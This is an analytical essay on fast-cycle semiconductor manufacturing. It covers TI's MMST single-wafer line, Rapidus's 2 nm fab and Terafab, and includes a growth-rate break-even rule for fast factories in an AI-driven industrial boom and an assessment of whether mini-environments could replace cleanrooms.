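TI tested the idea in the Microelectronics Manufacturing Science and Technology programme (MMST), which it ran for the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It won the contract in October 1988 and scheduled the final demonstration for April 1993, according to *Planning for the semiconductor manufacturer of the future*. The military wanted affordable chips in small numbers, including old types that nobody still made (Blasingame and Kinsella, 1993). Cincom, a software supplier, gives the two main targets in its case study *Texas Instruments achieves 10x faster wafer production and $30M fab cost target*: a fab was to cost $30 million instead of hundreds of millions, and cycle time was to fall from 30 days to three.

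In *Fast-cycle-time single-wafer IC manufacturing* (1994), Breedijk, Schaper and colleagues describe a "minifactory" with 34 single-wafer machines and no batch steps. Lamps heated each wafer quickly, and high pressure helped grow the thick oxide layers that would otherwise need hours in a furnace. Sensors inside the machines measured wafers during processing, which reduced the need for separate measuring steps.

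TI met the time target. *Exploring the limits of cycle time for VLSI processing* (Doering and Reed, 1994) reports that the line made chips with 0.35 µm features and 13 mask layers in under 72 hours. The process would have taken 17.5 hours without any waiting, and the machines were altering the wafer for only 9.4 of those hours. Even on this line, wafers could have spent up to three-quarters of their time waiting or moving. Doering and Reed thought about two hours per layer was possible under ideal conditions.

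A demonstration with few wafers provides little evidence about cost. Samuel Wood of Stanford's business school studied cost in *Cost and cycle time performance of fabs based on integrated single-wafer processing* (1997). He surveyed chipmakers, toolmakers and the technical literature, then simulated a conventional fab and an alternative one. The alternative fab used single-wafer tools for all heat treatment and for cleaning in the later stages. It joined tools into clusters wherever practical, so that a wafer could go straight from one step to the next, and took many measurements inside the tools.

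Cycle time fell by about half, with no significant change in the cost of a wafer. The improvement required both single-wafer tools and clusters. Pods of the usual size still seemed best for both fabs, so Wood's fast fab processed wafers one at a time but moved them in pods. In *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024), Rapidus's Kazunari Ishimaru cites simulations from 2000 that found cycle-time cuts of up to 60%. Those simulations were by Atsuyoshi Koike, who now heads Rapidus, so they aren't independent support for its plan.

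### Why large fabs adopted only part of it

Helms (2000) writes in *Fab Automation* that the industry had already moved 60% of the way to single-wafer processing by 1993. Bob Doering, MMST's manager, predicted that nearly all chipmaking could follow by the end of the decade. Heat treatment is the main exception. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that most fabs still anneal and oxidise more than two dozen wafers at once.

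Furnaces survived because they are cheap to run. *Comparison of the Performance of Single Wafer and Batch Systems* (2011) found in simulations that vertical furnaces had the best throughput and cost per wafer for every process that could use either a single-wafer or a batch tool. An existing fab that replaces its furnaces also has to characterise each affected process again. A chipmaker with large, steady orders has little reason to do that just to save a few weeks.

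Most products also don't need tiny production runs. Helms, who directed silicon research at TI, noted that design and mask costs usually make a one-wafer run too expensive. He saw the benefit in prototypes, debugging and learning to raise yield. By then, TI's own research and production fab had become fairly fast without fully copying MMST, taking under 18 hours per layer with ordinary 25-wafer lots.

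One company, Trecenti, a Japanese joint venture between Hitachi and Taiwan's UMC, did build a 300 mm fab with only single-wafer tools, and its engineers had to invent some of the cleaning chemistry. Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* reports a pace of one day per layer and a record of 5.8 days for a chip with 25 layers. Trecenti failed as a business, which its founder, Koike, blamed on its close ties to Hitachi (Patterson, *Rapidus CEO Chasing Single-Wafer-Processing Dream*, 2023). He may be right, but his explanation doesn't settle whether the line could have competed on cost.

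### Rapidus tries again at 2 nm

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022. It uses IBM's process technology in a new fab in Chitose, Hokkaido, and plans to process wafers one at a time at every step. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, has said that this can make cycle times two or three times faster and bring yields up to production quality 40% sooner than at other foundries, according to Design & Reuse. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* gives a target of three to six months for the yield ramp, compared with about a year elsewhere.

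The promised cycle times look less extreme next to the older lines. The table assumes 80 layers for a 2 nm chip.

| Line | Cycle time | Hours per layer |
|---|---|---|
| MMST demonstration, 13 layers | Under 3 days | Under 5.5 |
| Trecenti's record, 25 layers | 5.8 days | 5.6 |
| Typical 2 nm line, Rapidus's figure | 120 days | 36 |
| Rapidus, normal wafers, promised | 50 days | 15 |
| Rapidus, urgent wafers, promised | 15 days | 4.5 |

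Layers at 2 nm need more steps than layers did in 1993, so 4.5 hours per layer would be a considerable achievement. Fifteen hours seems plausible. But other fabs also move urgent wafers to the front of every queue, and those wafers determine how fast a fab learns. Rapidus's 15 days is therefore best compared with the time a rival takes to process urgent wafers, which is much less than 120 days.

Rapidus built its fab quickly. According to Converge Digest, it broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV scanner in December 2024 and made its first exposures in April 2025. It took 19 months to go from ground-breaking to a working scanner, much faster than is typical. On 10 July 2025, 12 days after the first wafers entered the line, Rapidus had working 2 nm transistors. Koike didn't disclose how many chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus'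 First Chip Prototype* (2025).

Progress since then has been slower. Processors need large amounts of SRAM, fast memory built into the chip itself. In November 2026, Shilov reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company could make transistors but had much more trouble combining them into memory cells. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, adds that Rapidus had missed a summer milestone for SRAM and yields were improving slowly.

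On 3 December 2026, Rapidus postponed its high-performance AI chips to the fiscal year that starts in April 2028, or later. It still plans to start making standard chips, for products such as cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028. According to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), a spokesperson said potential customers kept raising their requirements as AI advanced. The immediate problem is the high-performance design kit, the rules and models that customers need to design a chip for the process. Faisal reports that Rapidus expects to deliver it around 2028. TSMC also starts with easier products, so a staged launch isn't in itself a sign of failure.

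Rapidus's standard chips would arrive 49 to 54 months after ground-breaking and its AI chips after at least 55, compared with about four years for a conventional leading-edge fab. A new company would normally take longer than TSMC, so the fast line may well have helped Rapidus, but it hasn't produced a shorter lead time than a conventional fab's. At least 26 months separate Rapidus's first transistors from the planned start of production, which is enough for about 16 passes of 50 days. In the earlier model, four passes were enough. Either the line doesn't yet run at the promised speed, or engineers learn much less from a pass through an unfinished process than the model assumes.

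Rapidus would start as a mini-fab, with a capacity of 6,000 wafers a month at first and 25,000 about a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. Even 25,000 is only a quarter of a gigafab's capacity. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, counted 60 potential customers in July but none that had committed to volume orders. Wccftech's *Rapidus accelerates 2nm push and plans dramatic production expansion* links to a report that Fujitsu is working with Rapidus on a chip, but at 1.4 nm, a later generation than 2 nm.

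### Terafab puts everything on one site

Tesla and SpaceX are planning a very different kind of factory designed for speed, in Grimes County, Texas. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) describes a 100-million-square-foot building that would make logic and memory chips and do advanced packaging. It would produce more than a terawatt of computing hardware a year, measured by the power the chips draw. Musk has said that a fab needs no conventional cleanroom.

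The argument for one site is that engineers could design, make, package and test a chip, then correct the design, without sending it between companies. Suppose one loop takes 170 days: 30 for the design change, 10 for masks, 100 for wafers, 20 for packaging and tests, and 10 for shipping. Removing the shipping shortens the loop by 6%, while halving the wafers' cycle time shortens it by 29%. Putting everything on one site therefore saves much less time than a faster line would, though a single owner could also give test wafers priority at every step and let all its engineers see the same fault data. *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026) reports that Rapidus also aims to connect design, wafer processing, packaging and test data.

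A single site could also keep logic, memory and packaging capacity in balance. But a newcomer would have to master three kinds of manufacturing at once. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready on time, the chance of all three being ready on time would be one in eight. If memory or packaging were late, Terafab could buy it elsewhere, but only if suppliers had spare capacity.

The first phase is an investment of more than $16.8 billion, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Gov. Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion in Grimes County* (2026). Construction was under way by early December 2026, but it is unclear when it began. KTRH published *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) in August, but Graves's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County* (2026) reported in December that the company had filed permits and that its construction window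 was opening.

Peddie's *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* gives late 2027 as the target for the first chips and 2028 for volume production. The first chips would arrive about 16 months after August 2026, whereas Rapidus needed 19 months just to expose its first wafer. A smaller research fab at Tesla's site near Austin is supposed to start sooner and could give Terafab's engineers some practice. Peddie also writes that Terafab is licensing Intel's 14A process, which would spare it years of research, but he cites no contract. The schedule leaves almost no time for qualification, and Peddie cites a New York Times finding that Musk has delivered fewer than one in five of his public predictions as promised.

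The first phase is also small compared with the goal. If a processor with one large logic chip draws 1 kW, a terawatt means a billion processors a year. Making them would take about 2.8 million wafers a month at 30 working chips per wafer, which is the output of 28 gigafabs. At Creative Strategies' estimate of the cost of 2 nm capacity, $16.8 billion would buy 29,000 wafer starts a month, about 1% of what the goal requires, even if none of the money went to memory or packaging.

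| | Announced | Built or committed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidus's production | Standard chips from late 2027 or early 2028, AI chips from April 2028 or later | Completed fab, EUV in use, working transistors, missed SRAM milestone |
| Rapidus's capacity | 6,000 wafers a month, then 25,000 | No commercial output |
| Rapidus's customers | 60 potential customers | No committed volume customer as of July |
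| Rapidus's funding | About ¥1 trillion of private investment and over ¥2 trillion of private loans | Over ¥2.35 trillion of public funding, and ¥167.6 billion that private investors paid in by February |
| Terafab's production | First chips in late 2027, volume in 2028 | Early construction |
| Terafab's capacity | Over 1 terawatt a year | First phase announced at over $16.8 billion |
| Terafab's public support | Eight applications for tax limits | $30 million state grant |

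METI presented the targets for Rapidus's private funding in April 2026. Rapidus still has to raise most of that money, and investors may want to see working SRAM first.

### When speed is worth idle tools

A fab can shorten its queues by buying more tools than it strictly needs. The next table uses Kingman's approximation for a single tool to estimate the total time at a step, including the wait, as a multiple of the processing time.

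| Utilisation | Extra tools for the same output | Time at a step, V = 1 | Time at a step, V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 10 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 13% | 5 | 3 |
| 70% | 29% | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The best argument for single-wafer processing is that halving the variability at 90% utilisation shortens the time almost as much as cutting utilisation to 80%, without the extra tools. However, Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* reports that some tools process fewer wafers an hour this way and that the equipment is more complex and expensive.

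Whether those costs are worth paying depends on how many months they save. Shilov reports in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (2026) that Rapidus plans to charge about $20,000 a wafer. At that price, 25,000 wafers a month would bring in $500 million a month. If single-wafer tools added $1 billion to the cost of the fab, they would have to bring full output forward by two months to earn it back, and by more once materials and wages are counted.

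Idle tools are harder to justify when a fab can't buy more of them. With a fixed number of EUV scanners, a fab running at 80% utilisation instead of 90% loses a ninth of its output. If the shorter cycle brought full production forward by three months, the fab would stay ahead of one running at 90% in total output for 27 months and then fall behind. That is a poor tradeoff for AI chips in a long shortage, but it makes more sense for prototypes, products that lose value quickly and a process that engineers are still correcting.

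An owner can run a fab for speed during the ramp and for output later. The fab has few wafers and short queues during the ramp anyway, so running it for speed gives up little output. Once the process works, the owner can fill the tools and accept a longer cycle for ordinary wafers, while still rushing a few test wafers through.

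## The case from rapid industrial growth: when a worse factory that starts sooner wins

How much extra a company should pay for an earlier start depends on how fast its money could grow elsewhere. At 5% a year, a factory that opens two years sooner is worth about 10% more. If output doubled every year, it would be worth four times as much, and a crude factory that opened quickly could be worth more than an efficient one that opened late. Some researchers expect AI and robots to make such growth possible. They write about the whole economy and say little about fabs, but their argument is the best economic reason to build a fab that looks bad on the usual cost curves.

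### How fast an automated economy could grow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated the limit in a series of posts. The first, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on the machines and buildings each industry owns. Binder assumes that robots and AI systems do all the work, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that all output goes into expanding capacity. After allowing for the cost of robots and computing, more expensive raw materials, and construction delays, Binder estimates that the economy doubles in about 1.2 years if factories run around the clock.

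An average delay of two years between paying for a building and using it cuts the model economy's growth rate from 0.79 a year with no delay to 0.49, and raises its doubling time from under 11 months to 17. These figures leave out the more expensive raw materials.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar answer with a simpler method in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They divided the value of a factory's plant and equipment by the value the factory adds in a year. The result for American manufacturing in 2022 is about two years, and they expect night shifts and better management by AI to reduce it to a year or less.

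These are estimates of what full automation would allow, and growth would start more slowly. In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder expects electricity supply to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, but for choosing a factory design, it is more useful to ask how fast growth has to be before a quick, wasteful design wins.

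### The break-even rule

Suppose an industry has capital K, and each dollar of it produces k dollars of output a year. All output goes into new plant, which starts working L years later. Capital then grows at the rate

dK/dt = k × K(t − L)

If growth is steady, K is proportional to e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. Substituting this gives

g = k × e^(−gL)

Now compare a slow design with a fast one that needs more capital for each unit of yearly output. They support the same growth rate when

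capital needed by the fast design ÷ capital needed by the slow design = e^(g × years saved)

With k at 1 and L at three years, the growth rate g is about 0.35 a year, so output doubles every two years. A design that starts 2.5 years sooner could then need 2.4 times as much capital per unit of output and still tie with the slower design. If the economy is already doubling every year, it could need 5.7 times as much.

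| Growth of the economy | Allowance for 6 months saved | 1 year saved | 2.5 years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Doubling every 4 years | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.4 |
| Doubling every year | 1.41 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Doubling every 6 months | 2 | 4 | 32 |

The last row is based on Binder's third post, which estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if producers can change their methods to suit cheap robot labour.

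When lead times are long, shortening them raises growth about as much as making factories more productive does. Starting from k = 1 and L = 3, doubling productivity (k) raises the growth rate (g) from 0.35 to 0.48, and halving the lead time (L) has almost the same effect.

A company can use a version of the rule even if it doesn't expect an industrial explosion. For the yearly rate, it would combine its cost of capital with the yearly fall in the price of what it sells. If capital costs 10% a year and the price of a given chip falls 20% a year, opening 2.5 years sooner is worth a factor of 2.2, provided the later fab would have made the same chip.

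### What the rule means for small fabs

The earlier worked example gives the capital cost per wafer for small leading-edge lines that use standard tools. The next table converts each line's cost penalty into the head start the line would need to tie with a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month. The table covers tools only, and adds Minimal Fab at its 2020 cost and pace, compared by area of silicon.

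| Line | Capital compared with the large fab | Head start needed, doubling every 2 years | Head start needed, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 starts a month | 1.1 times | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10,000 starts, at least two of every tool | 1.4 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2,000 starts | 2.5 times | 32 months | 16 months |
| 2,000 starts, at least two of every tool | 5 times | 55 months | 28 months |
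| Minimal Fab | 63 times | 143 months | 72 months |

A head start can't be longer than the large fab's lead time, which is about 48 months on a new site. That rules out Minimal Fab at either growth rate, even before counting its much coarser circuits. A line with 10,000 starts needs such a short head start that a smaller building might be enough to provide it. The lines with 2,000 starts are in between. At yearly doubling they could win in theory, but tool installation, qualification and the yield ramp alone take well over a year, so a 28-month head start would leave little room for delays.

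The simple rule is also too generous to fast designs, because it treats a fab's whole cost as if the owner paid it on the first day. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that builders spend money gradually, so the average dollar waits only about half the construction time. TSMC's Texas plan, with its 38:62 split between buildings and tools, is a good test. Say the building money waits three years and the tool money one. If output doubles yearly, the fab's effective cost is

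0.38 × 2³ + 0.62 × 2¹ = 4.3 times its price

A small line that takes a year from order to output, with its money spent six months before output on average, has an effective cost of 1.4 times its price. It can therefore need about three times as much capital as the Texas fab and still tie with it. The simple rule, which counts only the start and finish dates, would have allowed eight times as much.

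The building accounts for 38% of the price but 71% of the effective cost, because the money spent on it is tied up longest. If TSMC could build it fast enough that this money was tied up for only one year, the multiplier would fall from 4.3 to 2, without changing the tools or giving up the efficiency of a 50,000-wafer fab. Rapid growth is therefore at least as good an argument for putting a large fab in a building that is cheap and quick to put up as for making the fab small.

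### Cheap plant that wears out

Rapid growth also makes durability less valuable. Each year, a dollar of plant costs its owner roughly the return available elsewhere plus the fraction that wears out. At a 5% return, a building that lasts 30 years costs 8.3 cents a year per dollar and one that lasts five years costs 25 cents, so the five-year building is the better buy only if its price is less than a third of the other's. At a 69% return, which doubles money every year when compounded continuously, the costs are 73 and 89 cents, and the five-year building is the better buy at anything below about 81% of the other's price. Binder argues that an economy doubling every year would grow a billionfold during a machine's 30-year life, so nearly all of the machine's useful years would come when it no longer mattered. Binder also argued for disposable infrastructure on Forethought's podcast.

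How far this applies to fabs depends on which parts can be built cheaply. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how much capital a shorter-lived design could save for each kind of equipment and structure. Factories, offices and other non-residential buildings accounted for about half of the resulting increase in growth. The estimates are rough engineering judgements not based on measurements, but the pattern is believable. A warehouse can have thinner walls, but an EUV scanner that aligned its layers less accurately would make bad chips. Tools are also most of a fab's cost, and their usual accounting life is already only five years.

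Building factories faster also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar say that new factories take one to two years to build today, and that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, at a very large added cost. They expect the added cost to be small if the doubling time is about two years. Capital cost in the formula therefore depends on lead time, and a designer who keeps cutting L will at some point raise the cost steeply.

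### Are smaller machines faster?

Small factories might also run faster for physical reasons. Carl Feynman, an engineer, argued in a comment on Binder's third post that most industrial processes run N times faster when everything is N times smaller, because a cutting tool or robot arm moving at the same speed has a shorter distance to cover. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the same reason for expecting assembly time to fall roughly in proportion to the size of the assembling machine, and Forethought adds that bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms.

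Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) applies this to a machine shop. A machinist needs about a year to build another shop. A robot in a shop scaled down to a fifth of the length would need about five weeks. The smaller scale cuts the time to a fifth and working day and night cuts it to a quarter of that, but the robot's clumsiness doubles it. The small shop would weigh 50 kg, while a full-sized robot shop would weigh 6,250 kg and take 25 weeks to copy itself. After a year, one shop of each kind would have become about a thousand small shops and four large ones, and the small ones would weigh twice as much in total. They could then build larger machines when someone needed large products.

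The reasoning is sound for cutting and assembling metal, but chipmaking depends much more on processes that don't speed up this way. Feynman lists ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors as exceptions. Suzuki's furnace for Minimal Fab, for example, saved time on everything except the heat treatment itself.

Minimal Fab's tools also shrank less than its wafers. Each cabinet has a volume of about 0.19 cubic metres and processes 1.23 cm² of silicon. At the same ratio, a tool for 300 mm wafers would take up 110 cubic metres, as much as a room six metres square and three metres high. An ordinary etching machine is much smaller. Pumps, screens, controllers and loaders take up space however small the wafer is.

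Feynman's shop also can't make its own electronics, so each copy needs about a kilogram of parts from outside, including all its chips. One reader of the post objected that most of the effort in building such a machine goes into those parts.

### Fabs do not build fabs

The growth formula assumes that a factory's output can become another factory of the same kind. That is nearly true of a whole industrial economy, but a fab makes only chips, and a new fab needs scanners and an ultrapure water plant, which can't be built from chips alone. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that the chip industry has used its own improved hardware for decades and has grown faster than the world economy, but its growth has not been explosive.

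For a single fab, g should therefore be the growth rate of the economy around it, or the return its owner could earn elsewhere. The rule then works much like an ordinary interest calculation, unless some input is scarce at any price. In that case, the owner should care about output per unit of that input.

EUV scanners are the obvious example. In the earlier worked example, a fab with 50,000 wafer starts needs 17 scanners, while five lines of 10,000 need 20 and 25 lines of 2,000 need 25. Suppose the supply of scanners grows by 14% a year, the rate the industry association SEMI projects for leading-edge capacity. To match the large fab's output from the same deliveries, the 10,000-start lines would have to put each scanner to work 15 months sooner, and the 2,000-start lines almost three years sooner. Only time saved after delivery counts, because slow construction before then doesn't leave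 a scanner idle. A large fab usually takes a year or two to go from delivery to volume output, so the 2,000-start lines can't save enough time, and it would be very hard for the 10,000-start lines to do so. The growth rate of the rest of the economy doesn't affect this comparison.

### Would chips hold everything else back?

Readers of Binder's first post raised this problem. One thought that leading-edge chip production was plausibly the main bottleneck to doubling the economy's physical capital, and that doubling chip production every year with current technology could be tricky. This reader still expected fairly fast growth overall. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the capital to be the bottleneck, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by producing more, but added that the question needed more detailed study because a larger sector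 of the model could hide a chip bottleneck.

The first part of the reply is right about spending, since data centres account for only 0.5% of output in the model's fastest-growing economy. But a sector that accounts for little spending can still be hard to expand. The model can miss this because it lets a sector grow whenever it can buy its inputs in the usual proportions, and ASML is far too small to have its own row in the tables.

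Companies could in principle make up for long lead times by starting more fabs, but it would be hard. If output doubles every year and a fab takes four years to build, they have to start 16 fabs for every one that opens. With a one-year lead time, they have to start only two. With the four-year lead time, they would also have to order tools for all 16 fabs from suppliers that may never have grown at anything like that rate. The first reader similarly thought the outcome depends on whether a huge increase in spending can make up for the industry's complexity and slowness. This reader suggested that chips might not become the bottleneck until the fourth doubling, but could well become one.

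Another reader asked whether the worry was about leading-edge chips or all chips. To this reader, expanding EUV production quickly might be hard, but expanding output at older nodes seemed very doable. This is a good point, since older processes don't need EUV machines, the scarcest tool, and TSMC's Kumamoto fab took only 32 months. Its importance for AI depends on how much useful computing older-node chips can deliver for the power and memory they use.

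### A fab engineer's lower estimate

An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States expects much less. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth rate of chip output by only 20–30% over the next two to three years. Leading-edge capacity would grow by 16.8–18.2% a year instead of 14%, and after three years it would be 59–65% larger than today instead of 48%.

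The engineer gives three main reasons. ASML makes few EUV machines, their lead times are 12–18 months, and ASML's specialised suppliers would have to expand too. Leading-edge fabs have historically taken one to two years to raise yield, and AI could speed up the analysis but not the test runs. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment faults appear only after weeks or months of testing.

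In this view, humanoid robots would add little because leading-edge fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair, and companies can train technicians in two years or less. This argument is persuasive for a finished fab, but less so for construction sites and toolmakers' workshops, where people still do much of the work.

The engineer is 70–80% confident about the bottlenecks but calls the growth figure a guess. That figure depends largely on the short period it covers. If a fab takes about four years, companies have already started nearly all the fabs that will open in the next three, and AI can only speed up the stages that remain. Binder mostly describes growth after a longer period of adjustment. Binder's third post deliberately excludes order backlogs and counts only the time needed to make and install a machine. For an EUV scanner, the engineer estimates that time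 at seven to nine months, about half the order time. Excluding backlogs makes sense once suppliers have grown along with everyone else, but during the first few years of a boom they could cause the longest wait.

The engineer would change this view if simulation could predict yield without running wafers, or if ASML went from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. A completely different way of printing fine patterns would also change it, if the method avoided EUV and companies could manufacture the equipment quickly in large numbers. The engineer sees no plausible route to any of these at present, though Substrate, Lace and Fab2 are all attempting something like the last.

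Such a machine would have to be quick to build as well as cheap and precise. If it were, the number of scanners would no longer limit small fabs, and the comparison would again depend on capital cost and time saved.

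## Can a clean space around the wafer replace the cleanroom?

If output doubles every year, the building accounts for most of the effective cost of TSMC's proposed Texas fab. Much of that building exists to keep air clean. Minimal Fab already works without a cleanroom by keeping just the space around the wafer clean, and Elon Musk believes a 2 nm fab could do the same. Large fabs have moved a long way in this direction since the 1980s, but they still keep the air around their tools clean, mainly because people have to open the tools for repair.

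### How particles and vapours ruin chips

A particle on a wafer can block the light during an exposure, shield a spot from etching or join two wires. Even a particle narrower than the wires can cause damage. *Clean-room Technologies for the Mini-environment Age* (Kure, Hanaoka et al., 2007) quotes an industry roadmap that set the limit on particle size at about half the smallest feature, or 33 nm for 65 nm features and 13 nm for 25 nm features.

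Ordinary particle filters let molecules through. Ammonia neutralises the acid that makes modern resists work, and organic vapours condense on the wafer and spoil the next film. For 25 nm features, the roadmap's limits were 2,500 parts per trillion of ammonia and 0.5 nanograms of condensed organic matter per square centimetre after a day's exposure, roughly 1% of a layer one molecule thick.

The ISO standard grades air by the number of particles at least 0.1 µm wide in a cubic metre. Class N allows 10^N of them, so ISO 1 allows 10 and ISO 6 allows a million. ISO 9, which is close to ordinary room air, allows a billion. A flat of 100 square metres at ISO 1 would contain no more than 3,000 particles, according to 凤凰网's *想让黄仁勋当CEO？* (2026). An older American standard counts particles per cubic foot, according to HORIBA's *Cleanroom Classification Chart (ISO Class 1 to 9)*, and its class 1,000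 is about the same as ISO 6.

The number of particles that land on each square centimetre of an exposed wafer is

n = c × v × t

where c is the number of particles per cubic centimetre of air, v the speed at which they drift onto the surface and t the exposure time. Suppose v is 0.001 cm a second, an illustrative value, and the wafer spends 100 seconds exposed at each of 1,000 steps. If one particle in ten is fatal, the earlier yield formula, Y = e^(−A × D), with D equal to n ÷ 10, gives the share of otherwise good chips that survive.

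| Air at the wafer | Particles per cubic metre | Landing per cm² | Surviving AI chips (8 cm²) | Surviving small chips (1 mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| ISO 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| ISO 4 | 10,000 | 1 | 45% | 99.9% |
| ISO 6 | 1 million | 100 | None | 90% |
| ISO 9 | 1 billion | 100,000 | None | None |

Actual results depend on airflow, static charge and how well the cleaning steps work, and the table leaves out particles smaller than 0.1 µm. Even so, ISO 4 air could be clean enough for small sensors but far too dirty for AI processors.

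### From clean rooms to clean boxes

In an open "ballroom" cleanroom, the tools share one large hall. imec's *Inside the cleanroom* describes how ceiling fans push filtered air down in a smooth flow that sweeps particles out through vents in the floor. At 0.4 metres a second, the air crosses a room four metres high in ten seconds. Ducts carry it back up to the ceiling, and Kure and colleagues estimate that the ducts take up about 10% of the floor. The air around a wafer may be dirtier than the room's rating suggests. MKS's *cleanroom air delivery* notes that the rating applies to a room without people or equipment, and that people are usually the main source of particles.

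Engineers at Hewlett-Packard proposed a way around this in 1984. Their Standard Mechanical Interface, or SMIF, kept a cassette of wafers in a closed box. When an operator placed the box on a tool, the box's door and the tool's door opened together, trapping the dust on their outer faces between them. The wafers then entered an enclosure with its own filtered air. Fabs that use 300 mm wafers adopted a similar box, a pod that opens at the front and is carried from tool to tool by overhead vehicles. Many of these fabs also flush the pods with nitrogen to remove moisture, oxygen and the vapours that freshly processed wafers give off.

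*Semiconductor Fabs I* (2025), a guide to chipmaking equipment, describes how a wafer moves through a tool that builds part of a transistor. A robot in a sealed enclosure with a fan and filter on top lifts the wafer out of its pod and places it in a small chamber. After pumps remove the air from the chamber, a second robot moves the wafer through four treatments without taking it out of the vacuum: growing an oxide, adding nitrogen, heating, and depositing silicon. The wafer returns to its pod the same way and, if everything works, is never exposed to the air of the room.

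Fabs could therefore let the room get dirtier while they made the space around the wafer cleaner. The roadmap called for ISO 6 in the room and ISO 2 at the wafer for 65 nm features. At 25 nm, the targets were ISO 7 and ISO 1. Kure and colleagues expected the room to reach ISO 8, close to ordinary air, after 2019. Leading-edge fabs may have kept their rooms cleaner than these plans required. Even so, a modern fab does not need ISO 1 air throughout the building, so removing its cleanroom would save less than if it did.

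### What the room still does

Kure and colleagues say that equipment maintenance determines how clean the room must be. Clean room air also limits the damage if a seal fails. Under the assumptions above, one minute of exposure through a faulty seal would ruin about 5% of a wafer's AI chips in ISO 6 air and all of them in ISO 9 air.

Enclosures normally keep their air at a slightly higher pressure than the room, so small leaks blow outwards. But the dirtier the room, the smaller the share of its particles an enclosure can let in. To hold ISO 1 inside an ISO 6 room, it can let in only one in 100,000. In an ISO 9 room, the limit is one in 100 million.

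A fab also needs stable floors and temperatures. imec's cleanroom stands on pillars set deep in the ground to isolate it from vibration, and Kure's team built a chamber for inspection equipment that keeps its air temperature within 0.001°C over ten minutes. A building without filtered air would still need stable floors, and either the building or the tools would have to control the temperature.

Sealing the wafer does little to stop contamination carried on parts. Copper ruins transistors if it reaches bare silicon, and Electronics360's *Semiconductor Value Chain* warns that even a tiny wrench that sheds a flake of copper can cause massive failures. Fabs therefore mark tools and spare parts for use in either copper or copper-free areas, and they would need to do so just as much without a cleanroom.

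### What Minimal Fab measured

In Minimal Fab, the wafer is always in one of three sealed spaces: the shuttle, the docking port or the process chamber. Khumpuang and Hara tested the shipping case, wafer carrier, load lock and process chamber separately with a particle counter and found that the system met ISO 4. *Analyses on Cleanroom-Free Performance and Transistor Manufacturing Cycle Time of Minimal Fab* (Khumpuang, Imura and Hara, 2015) reports ISO 4 in the chamber and transfer system while the surrounding room was at ISO 9.

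The air inside was therefore about 100,000 times cleaner than the air outside, the same ratio as between an ISO 6 cleanroom and the ISO 1 space around a leading-edge wafer. This is impressive for small, cheap tools, but Minimal Fab started with much dirtier air, and the air inside was still 1,000 times dirtier than ISO 1. A particle count also doesn't show whether the remaining particles leaked in or came from the tool's own moving parts, in which case better seals wouldn't help.

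Feature size widens the gap, because smaller features are vulnerable to more of the particles in the same air. The smallest gates in Khumpuang and Hara's test were 1 µm long, and the transistors in Hara's 2018 slides had 10 µm gates. By the half-a-feature rule, a 1 µm gate is vulnerable to particles of 0.5 µm or more, and ISO 4 air contains about 350 of those per cubic metre. In the ISO formula, the count is proportional to particle width to the power of −2.08. Extending the formula down to 13 nm, well below the standard's range, gives about 700,000 particles of that size or larger per cubic metre, or 2,000 times as many.

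Tests of two working transistors suggest that chemical contamination was low enough for simple devices. Khumpuang and colleagues made one entirely on Minimal Fab tools and measured 7.7 × 10¹⁰ interface states per square centimetre. These are electrically active flaws where the silicon meets its oxide, and contamination can increase their number. The transistor leaked only four trillionths of an amp when off. Khumpuang and Hara had found 2.3 × 10¹⁰ interface states per square centimetre in a transistor made partly on conventional equipment.

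But they are weak evidence about particles, because test transistors cover so little area. A Minimal Fab test wafer can hold 99 p-type transistors. If each gate measures 10 by 100 µm, the gates together cover 0.001 cm². At one fatal defect per square centimetre, 99.9% of such wafers would have no damaged gates, while almost every large AI chip would fail.

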